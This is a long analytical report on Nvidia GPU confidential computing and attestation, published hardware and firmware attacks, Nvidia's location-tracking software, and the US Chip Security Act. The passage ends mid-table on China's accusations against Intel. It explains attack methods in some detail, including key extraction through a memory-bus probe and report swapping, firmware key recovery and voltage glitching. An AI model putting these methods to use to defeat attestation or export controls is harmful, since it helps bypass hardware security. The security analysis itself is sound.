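The FSP presumably also checks that the public key is Nvidia's, as is usual for signed firmware. Some boards add a security chip, made by Microchip, that checks the FSP's firmware alongside the FSP's boot ROM.

Nvidia bundles the FMC and the GSP firmware with its driver, so an ordinary driver update can replace the code that manages the GPU. This makes flaws easy to fix, but it also lets Nvidia change that code throughout a GPU's working life, provided the owner installs the update.

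The kernel documentation describes the FSP-led process for both generations. But Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP in a similar way on Blackwell. Nvidia may be moving early security functions into SEC2.

According to the kernel documentation, software can also use the FSP to read or change settings called "knobs" without installing new firmware. Examples include confidential mode, memory error correction and NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Each knob has a current value and a stored value that applies on later boots.

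### A confidential session, step by step

A GPU cannot form an enclave alone. It needs a virtual machine on the CPU, protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, to run the Nvidia driver and hold the sensitive data before it goes to the GPU. A session proceeds roughly as follows.

Once turned on, confidential mode takes effect when the GPU next resets. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory. A firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the control registers, the small storage locations software uses to configure the chip.

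**Agreeing on keys.** The driver and the GSP use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, to agree on a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands, memory transfers and fault reports |
| SEC2 | 6 | Signed and encrypted commands, including commands to wipe memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data |

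The H100 has eight copy engines, which are circuits that move data between the CPU and the GPU. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system, which makes 32 keys in total.

**Checking the GPU.** Software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's certificates and attestation report, then compares the report with Nvidia's reference values. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work. The order may vary, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system in which the GPU releases its session keys only after this check.

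**Moving data.** The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the CPU cannot read the GPU's protected region. The sender therefore encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both sides and the host can read. A copy engine fetches the data and decrypts it inside the GPU. Each channel also keeps a counter that is used in the encryption, so an old message causes an error if the host resends it.

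**Cleaning up.** SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

The GPU processes data in unencrypted form. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or the NVLink traffic between H100s. The memory is in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues say that anyone who opened the package to probe it would risk destroying the chip. The unencrypted NVLink traffic is a more practical problem because large models need several GPUs. Without encrypted NVLink, the GPUs have to send their data through the host over encrypted PCIe.

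*Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell encrypts both. NVIDIA advertises encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs and says models run at up to 98% of their normal speed. An AI developer and a foreign rival who wanted to test a large model in an enclave would have good reason to choose Blackwell.

### Certificates that lead back to Nvidia

Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs reports with another key, the Attestation Key, which it derives from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware should therefore produce a different signing key. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues had suggested something similar for AMD, whose signing key depends only on version numbers.

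Five certificates connect the attestation report to Nvidia. The first contains the public half of the Attestation Key and is signed with the Device Identity Key. The other four belong to the device, Nvidia's provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. The checking software gets the first two from the GPU and the other three from the driver, but it replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also uses an Nvidia online service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

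The report contains 64 measurement records, mostly hashes of firmware and settings, and identifies the versions of the driver and the card's start-up firmware. The checking software downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct values for those versions and compares the records with it.

Nvidia supplies the identity key, the certificates, the revocation service and the list of correct values. A GPU with harmful firmware would still pass attestation if Nvidia had signed that firmware and listed its values as correct. Because the software downloads the list from Nvidia on demand, Nvidia could in principle give one customer a different list. A customer could check for this by keeping old lists and comparing them with other customers' lists.

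Nvidia can also exert control by revoking a GPU's certificate. The GPU would keep working, but nobody who followed the normal procedure would send it secrets. The online checks may also show Nvidia when someone is verifying a particular GPU. Both follow from the documented design and are not evidence of a hidden channel. But if rival states relied on a test that needs live responses from an American company's servers, that company, and potentially the US government, could interrupt it.

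### What the open driver reveals

Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver and its attestation software, nvTrust. But the firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is closed, as is most of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. The driver's code shows which commands the driver sends to the GSP, but not how the GSP carries them out.

Gu and colleagues started with the open parts of the system. They added logging to the driver to record what it sent to each processor, and matched the intercepted commands against 1,588 command codes from Nvidia's developer kit. To follow closed programs, they replaced the software libraries those programs use with modified versions that showed when a program encrypted something. They then compared the results with Nvidia's patents, which give more detail than its white papers but in broad legal language. They ran their tests on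 an AMD server with H100 GPUs, but could use only one GPU at a time in confidential mode.

They also tested the firewall by reading every control register address that the host can see, about 4.2 million. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 addresses still returned something else. Nvidia has said that the host needs some registers for basic management. The researchers could not find out what the registers at those 1,042 addresses do, and asked Nvidia to explain them.

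### Leaks around the encrypted data

The researchers identified six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for weaknesses in each:

| Route | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The host can read information about each command and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Timing gives some indication of the size of a transfer |
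| Memory fault reports | The host can see when a new fault occurs, a low risk because faults are rare |
| Shared CPU and GPU memory | Part of SEC2's command queue is unprotected, though signatures may still block altered commands |
| Memory wiping | The host can read the wipe commands and tamper with the signal that wiping has finished |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

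The GSP's commands, for example, leak information because the driver encrypts them but not the queue that holds them. A table in ordinary memory lists the address of every part of the queue, and its first entry is the table's own address. An attacker on the host can therefore find the table by searching memory, one page at a time, for a location that contains its own address. The attacker can then find each message's header, and the length given there can reveal the type of command.

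None of these leaks exposed a model's weights or a user's prompts. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". In the AI test example, the rival that owns the machine might learn when the model was working and roughly what kind of operation it was running. Dropped or repeated management commands could disrupt the test, although the researchers did not show that anyone could use them to change a result.

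The last row of the table matters more, because weights and prompts travel through CUDA. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA obtain the right keys for encrypting this data and reasoned that it must encrypt the data before sending it over PCIe, but they could not check that it always does. They reported their findings to Nvidia's security team.

They also found no hidden channel of the kind China suspects in the H20, another Hopper chip, but their method could hardly have found one. It recorded traffic between the driver and the GPU, so it would have missed a function that stayed dormant in the GSP's firmware until a secret trigger activated it.

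### A genuine GPU report from another computer

In October 2025 researchers made an unprotected machine pass Nvidia's attestation without breaking any of the GPU's processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they attacked the CPU's part of the confidential computing system.

Researchers placed a probe between a memory module and the motherboard of an Intel server and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system to direct the target data to the probed memory channel and force the processor to read it from memory at the right moment.

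The attack works because Intel's memory encryption is deterministic: the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted pattern. Someone who can't decrypt the memory can therefore still recognise a value that appears twice. The researchers watched the Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys while it computed a signature. That kind of signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

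*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

where *h* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *k* is a secret number that the signer uses only once. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large fixed number.) The signing program looks up entries in a table according to successive pieces of *k*. By matching the encrypted entries, the researchers learned which ones the program used, and so worked out *k*. Since *r*, *s* and *h* are known, the private key follows:

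*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*.

The attack needed only one signature to recover a key from a recent Xeon server chip. The server had all current updates, and Intel's attestation service rated it as fully trusted. Mark Ermolov's earlier extraction of Intel root keys had involved only low-power processors. With the Xeon key, the researchers could sign an Intel attestation report for any machine.

Nvidia's report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode, and the software in the CPU's enclave confirms that this GPU is attached to this machine. Once the researchers could forge the enclave's report, they took a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Programs that relied on both reports accepted a machine that had no protection.

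A rival state hosting an AI test could use this method to obtain the developer's weights. It would use a key from one Intel server and a real report from a GPU kept elsewhere. The test by Trask and colleagues used the same combination of chips, but outsiders would find it much harder to attach a probe in Google's own cloud.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that binds the two reports more closely by putting the Nvidia report inside the Intel report, so that Intel's signature covers both. This prevents someone from swapping in another GPU's report later. Someone who can forge Intel's signature can still put any GPU report inside.

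### Why the chip makers will not fix it

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that Intel does not promise its enclaves will stop such physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the memory encryption of existing chips with a microcode update. They also recovered a signing key from a program inside an AMD enclave on a processor of the same generation as Turin. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because it does not promise protection against such physical attacks either.

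Nvidia could do little about this because its design inherits the assumptions of the CPU's enclave. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the protected virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The Hacker News (2025) reports that two similar attacks on servers with older memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier.

One proposed remedy is to prove where a machine is. Attestation shows what code is running but not where, so Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose combining it with evidence from a security module in the host machine. A customer could then confirm that the enclave is in a trusted data centre. Another approach is to accept reports only from a list of processors whose physical security someone has checked. Both make sense for customers of a commercial cloud. When the machine is in a rival's own building,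 however, proof of its location would only confirm that the rival has physical access to it. The two states would need a site that both guard, or at least a way to ensure that nobody opens the server.

### Breaking into Ampere's signed firmware

Outsiders have broken most deeply into older GPUs without confidential computing. Most of this work concerns the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card that Nvidia launched in 2021. It contains the same chip as the A100, Nvidia's Ampere-generation data-centre GPU, but with much of the chip's speed and memory locked.

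KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a paper in June 2026 on the card's Falcon security processor. Pry found a way around a standard defence against memory overflows without using Nvidia's signing keys.

In *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt, Krohn (2026) described one such attack. Nvidia distributed each piece of firmware in two versions, one with production keys and one with test keys. It encrypted the test version in a mode that always turns the same block of data into the same encrypted block, so the empty space at the end of each program showed up as a repeating pattern. Krohn and collaborators knew that this space contained only zeros, so they could check guesses at the key. The key was a simple rearrangement of a well-known sequence of digits.

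They used it to decrypt the Booter, the heavy-secure program in Ampere's start-up chain, and found an overflow in it. Like the researchers who broke into Intel's ME in 2017, they could then exploit genuine signed code instead of forging a signature. The exploit restored the card's full computing speed and 64 gigabytes of memory.

In November, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reported a physical attack on the same chip. Someone who has the card can burn fuses of their choice by briefly disturbing the voltage. Kate turned an 8-gigabyte card into the equivalent of an 80-gigabyte A100 and restored features such as NVLink. Consumer cards have similar weaknesses. A firmware exploit removed a limit on their AI performance, according to *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* (Tom's Hardware).

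These attacks do not break an H100 enclave. Hopper no longer uses the Booter to start the GSP, and the work on Ampere does not show that Hopper's fuses can be changed in the same way. But the weak test key and the overflow cast some doubt on how carefully Nvidia wrote and protected the most privileged code on its GPUs. Voltage attacks worked on three successive generations of AMD's server processors, so without a published test it would be unwise to assume that Hopper resists them.

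### Other flaws from 2025 and 2026

Several other recent flaws concern different products or different kinds of attacker:

- *PAGE404* (2026) describes leaks in Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU. A program in one isolated part of the GPU could spy on work in another, and could learn something about a customer's CPU work even if that customer was not using the GPU. The attacker only has to share the chip. Nvidia acknowledged the findings.
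- The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack on a workstation card. Rowhammer attacks access memory so intensively that neighbouring bits change. This one got past the card's error correction and gave the attacker full control of the host computer.
- ONEKEY found a way around secure start-up on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers that engineers build into robots and other machines. It requires physical access and has a severity of 7.0. ONEKEY lists corrected versions of the software.
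- Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, had flaws in a piece of firmware called SROOT. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-33199* rates one at only 3.2, because the attacker already needs high privileges. Vulners describes another, CVE-2025-33190, that might let an attacker run code.

The leaks between customers matter little for an AI test on a machine that nobody else is using. The Jetson flaw is more relevant because it let someone with physical access bypass signed start-up. But Jetson boards start differently from data-centre GPUs, so the flaw does not directly apply to those GPUs.

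### Why a shorter list of flaws proves little

Researchers have run their own code on Intel's ME and AMD's PSP, and have extracted secrets that both companies' attestation depends on. None of the published work described above did either on the FSP, GSP or SEC2 of an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. This may be partly because Nvidia's newer design is better. Hopper replaced several start-up stages with a single exchange of messages, which leaves fewer places for mistakes.

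Nvidia's system has had much less scrutiny than Intel's and AMD's. Intel's ME and AMD's PSP were on the market for years before Nvidia introduced confidential computing with Hopper. Google's security researchers published reviews of AMD's enclave processor in 2022 and of Intel's TDX in 2023, and AMD has released some of its firmware source code. Gu and colleagues had to begin by working out what each of Nvidia's processors was for.

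Access to the hardware is another obstacle. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s with confidential mode for production use, and that no cloud yet offered it on the Blackwell B100. A cloud customer cannot solder a probe to the server or disturb its voltage. Cheap hardware seems to have helped researchers study Ampere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* puts the price of a mining card at $250, and unlocking one gave its owner something close to an A100. Even so, about five years passed between the card's launch and the first of these publications.

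H100s will also become cheap as data centres replace them, and independent researchers will then be able to experiment on them more freely. A government laboratory can buy the GPUs now, and it may prefer to keep any flaw it finds secret.

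## Restrictions that vendors and lawmakers have openly built or proposed

Nvidia's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't be sure what the company could do with a GPU after selling it, but some of its controls are public. In 2021 it sold graphics cards that slowed down when their owners mined cryptocurrency, and since 2025 it has offered software that reports roughly where its data-centre GPUs are. The US Congress is now close to requiring some kind of location check on exported AI chips. Controls like these show that a vendor can limit or monitor a chip it has sold, but they are not evidence that any vendor does so secretly.

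### Graphics cards that slowed down for miners

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find one. A card's "hash rate", the speed at which it computed hashes, determined how much its owner earned from mining. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Miners could instead buy cards from a separate line, the CMP series, which later included the CMP 170HX that researchers unlocked in 2026.

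The driver checked for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate when it found them, while games ran at full speed. Owners could not simply install an altered driver. According to Nvidia, a secure handshake between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

Within weeks, in March 2021, Nvidia released a test driver (version 470.05) with development code accidentally left in. This code switched off the limiter in certain configurations. The handshake did not prevent this because the driver was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but owners who had a copy could keep using it. From May, Nvidia shipped revised RTX 3060 cards that needed a newer driver. It also added the limiter to new versions of several faster cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate".

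Miners also found ways around the limiter itself. In August 2021, the mining program NBMiner reached about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them.

Between those two releases, the criminal group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The group also leaked two expired Nvidia certificates for signing software, which other criminals used to pass off malware as Nvidia software. The limiter had given attackers one more reason to target Nvidia, which holds the signing keys.

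Nvidia told buyers about the limiter in advance and did not slow down cards it had already sold, so the limiter was not a backdoor. But it shows that a vendor can recognise one kind of program on someone else's machine and slow it down without sending a command or needing a network connection. The same approach could in principle slow down AI training, but owners would have a strong motive to defeat it, and the mining limiter was defeated after only about 15 months.

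### A proposal to license chips

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed "on-chip governance", the use of controls inside AI chips for national security. A chip could, for example, help enforce export controls, the rules on which countries and companies may buy it. The report argues that leading AI chips already have many of the necessary features, such as signed firmware and attestation, but that vendors would have to harden them against well-funded attackers with physical access to the chip.

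One of the report's ideas is an operating licence, a digital permit that the chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Without a valid permit, the chip would stop working or slow down. The report says that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or backdoors. A published licence scheme would need neither, but it would still contain a kill switch, because whoever issues the permits could disable a chip by not renewing its permit.

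US lawmakers considered both licensing and location checks. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Foster accepted that the second part would be technically harder. Nvidia said publicly at the time that it could not track its products after selling them.

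### How a delay reveals a distance

Seven months later, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum. If a server sends a message and gets the chip's reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 kilometres if the signal went by fibre.

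| Round trip | Farthest possible distance, vacuum | Farthest possible distance, fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 milliseconds | 75 km | 50 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

The vacuum figure is the safer one to use against a smuggler, who might use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

These figures are upper limits because cables follow indirect routes, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to prepare its answer. Each extra millisecond makes the chip look up to 150 kilometres farther away than it is. A smuggler can also add delay, but cannot remove the time the signal takes to travel. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a particular server, but not that it is far away.

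Suppose a company in Singapore has a licence for some GPUs. If the GPUs answer a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, they can't be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need an answer in under a millisecond to rule out mainland China.

Supporters of location checks disagree about how precise they would be. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Reuters that the checks would give a general, country-level location. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). For that precision, the chip would have to respond within about half a millisecond at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 0.8 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre. This looks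 possible only with a trusted server close to the data centre and very little added delay. The country-level estimate is the better guide to what a small number of servers could achieve.

### Why the reply needs a signature

A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the messages while the GPU worked in China. According to Reuters, Nvidia's software uses the GPU's confidential computing features, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell because that generation has more security features for attestation. Nvidia has not described the exchange in detail, but presumably the GPU signs a one-time number from the server, as in ordinary attestation. The computer in Singapore could not produce that signature itself, and forwarding the number to the GPU in China would delay the reply.

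The check fails if someone extracts the GPU's key. The decoy could then sign the messages itself, and the GPU would seem to be in Singapore wherever it was. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors, but no one has published an extraction from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. A smuggling network that moves chips worth billions of dollars could afford to attempt one.

### What "opt-in" meant, and how it changed

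Nvidia now calls the software Fleet Intelligence. At launch, customers could choose whether to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes how it runs on the customer's machines and sends measurements to a dashboard hosted by Nvidia. Besides location, it reports power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, and whether the machines run matching software. Nvidia publishes the source code and says the program can only observe. It could not switch off a GPU even if its data showed Nvidia that the GPU was in China.

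A customer can therefore check what the program collects and can remove the program. The signed firmware underneath remains closed, so the open program does not limit what Nvidia could do by other means. Nvidia also receives the measurements, and CAIS Action Fund itself notes that patterns of power use could reveal when a company is training AI models.

Smugglers would not install optional software, but the software could still help investigators. Honest owners could use it to prove where their chips are, leaving investigators fewer chips to look for. Fist made this argument about location checks in general. He said the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had no idea which exported chips to investigate first.

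On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia says this is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. In its own statement, Nvidia does not limit the requirement to Southeast Asia, mention partner status, or give a start date or a penalty for refusing.

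Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Within a year, software that Nvidia had presented as optional became mandatory for one group of foreign buyers, and its reports are now used in US government audits. It is still optional for other customers, and Nvidia has announced no change in what it can do.

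### The Chip Security Act and its place in the defence bill

Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced on 15 May 2025 with Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobby group that supports the bill. The version posted by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga (*Chip Security Act*, 2025) presents location checks partly as a way to relax other controls, since trusted countries might receive larger and faster shipments.

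The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the official action line in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* both give the vote as 42 to 0.

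Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report on the senator's website, said that the Senate's package of agreed changes to its defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

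On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law, but Congress had not released the final text when Faisal's report came out.

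### What chip makers would have to do

The most recent full version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill on 28 June. Under it, the Commerce Department has a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that someone can reliably check whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could take several forms:

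- Inspectors could audit or count the chips on site from time to time.
- A US-headquartered company, or another one that Commerce trusts, could attest that all the chips are accounted for.
- The chip could answer messages from a trusted server, the delay method described above.
- Commerce could accept any other method that gives significant confidence.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The rules would cover GPUs and similar chips for data centres outside the United States, but not ordinary CPUs, so they would not apply to Intel's ME or AMD's PSP. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and Commerce met certain other conditions.

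The bill has become weaker and slower since 2025. The main deadline grew from 180 days in the original to a year in the version that the committee approved in March, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Commerce must also study stronger mechanisms, but might not require them until about four years after the law takes effect. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The March version required owners or sellers to report chips whose location they could not confirm, but Huizenga's June version lets Commerce decide whether to require this.

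### What the bill says about kill switches

Under Huizenga's text of the bill, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully weaken the chip's cybersecurity. (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.) This wording is narrower than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and the words "backdoor" and "spyware" do not appear.

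The bill does not order the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it does not ban one outright either. A vendor could still build one voluntarily, and another provision lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms later if it finds them appropriate. A court might well read the clause on kill switches as a sign that Congress did not want them, although Congress could easily have written an explicit ban, such as "the Secretary may not require a kill switch."

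An earlier text of the bill gave critics grounds for concern. It told Commerce to assess additional mechanisms that would check what work a chip was doing, slow the chip down or disable it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Huizenga's June text no longer asks for that assessment by name, but it tells Commerce to study methods of preventing "unauthorized use", which is broad enough to include some of those mechanisms. Commerce would also have to examine whether each method might create new security flaws or reduce performance, and how easily people could defeat it.

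### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups have also argued that vendors should first test location checks globally, and that many data centres are not connected to outside networks. Two of the groups warned that tracking could make American chips less competitive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries mainly that the mechanisms would introduce new security flaws.

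CAIS Action Fund answers that working prototypes already run on H100s, and that proof at global scale is impossible until deployment is allowed. It says isolated data centres could use inspections instead. On competitiveness, it argues that without location checks the United States must either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, both of which help China.

The objection about isolated sites matters for AI tests between rival states, because both sides would want the test machine disconnected from the internet. Regularly exchanging messages with a server run by Nvidia would conflict with that. Inspection avoids the problem but requires the host state to admit inspectors.

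Supporters also reject comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private communications. They point out that a location check needs no new hardware and does not read the data on the chip. They are right that the purpose is different. Their claim that companies, not the government, would hold the location data is harder to accept, because Huizenga's text lets Commerce verify the location of any covered chip in a foreign country and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty on AI. A foreign government might see it as a way for the United States to track its computing capacity.

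### Foster's account of what Nvidia said

Foster says Nvidia privately contradicted the industry's doubts about feasibility. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. According to Foster, when the technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

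Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account is believable, since Nvidia had already released software that locates its GPUs. CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In 2025, two sources told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres.

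Nvidia and its industry association may also have been answering different questions. Software can clearly locate the chips of a cooperative customer, so "Of course we can do this" could be true in that case. It could be too optimistic about a check that must still work when the owner wants to defeat it and may have taken the chip apart, which is much harder to build.

Foster also plans to return to the second half of the 2025 proposal. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. The licence requirement resembles the operating licence in the CNAS report. Foster has not published a text, so it is unclear who would issue the licences, how often owners would have to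 renew them, or what would happen to a chip that lost its connection.

### Whether an open check can stay limited

Nvidia says that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors," a statement CAIS Action Fund quotes with approval. The statement is correct by the usual meaning of "backdoor", because a program that customers install themselves, and whose source code they can read, is not a hidden means of access. Nvidia has strongly denied that its chips contain backdoors, though US calls for location checks led China's internet regulator to summon the company for questioning.

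"Controlled by the user" is the part most likely to change. If US law or Nvidia's terms of sale require the software, users will still be able to read its code but not to remove the software without consequences. Critics argue that governments tend to find new uses for a control channel once it exists, and events since 2025 give them some support. Nvidia extended the mining limiter from one card to several and made its location software compulsory for some foreign customers. Foster already wants to add licences to the location checks, although the first bill has not yet become law.

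However, as the Chip Security Act moved through Congress, lawmakers removed its instruction to assess kill switches and workload checks and extended its deadlines. Rehman assumes that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines. A secret channel would not face the lobbying that a public proposal can attract.

Nvidia already has the power that critics sometimes imply the location check would give it. It signs the firmware that manages its GPUs, and the mining limiter showed that it can make a chip treat one program differently from another. The location check would add regular contact between the chip and a server, and a legal reason to maintain it. That would make a later licensing scheme easier to introduce, because the software and servers would already be in place and owners would be used to reporting.

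An operating licence would be a much bigger change than a location check for states that wanted to run AI tests on American GPUs. A location check might show the US government where the test machine was, but the government could stop the test by letting a licence expire, without needing a hidden channel.

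## China's accusations against Intel and Nvidia

In October 2024 a Chinese industry association accused Intel of secretly installing backdoors, drawing on flaws and settings that researchers had published years earlier. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a GPU it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator drew on features that American politicians wanted built into exported chips. Neither accuser produced a new technical finding, but parts of both accusations are accurate.

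### Five complaints about Intel

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China posted an article on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, asking the government to review the security of Intel's products. Kankan News, a Shanghai news site, carried the text. Much of the article is about problems unrelated to the Management Engine (ME), including flaws in Intel's main processors such as Downfall, which can expose encryption keys. The association said Intel had known about Downfall since 2022 and kept selling affected chips until the flaw became public in August 2023. It also complained that Intel took half a year to explain why some of its desktop processors kept crashing.

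A third complaint accuses Intel of monitoring users under the pretext of remote management. The evidence concerns the baseboard management controller, a separate processor on server boards that lets administrators restart a machine or reinstall its software remotely. The association pointed to a serious flaw in this controller from 2019. It also found that Intel's last firmware update for one server board, from December 2022, contained a web server program dating from March 2014. Shipping software that is nearly nine years old is careless, but the association gave no example of Intel monitoring anyone through it.

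The association ended with political grievances. It said that Intel had received $8.5 billion in grants and $11 billion in cheap loans under the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises chip factories. It also said that Intel had told suppliers to avoid goods and labour from Xinjiang and had stopped supplying Chinese companies such as Huawei.

### Checking the claims about the NSA

The accusation about the ME comes fourth, under a heading that flatly accuses Intel of secretly installing backdoors. Most of the individual facts beneath it are right or nearly right:

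| The association's claim | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Intel has embedded the ME in almost all its CPUs since 2008 | Nearly right: most Intel chipsets have had one since then |
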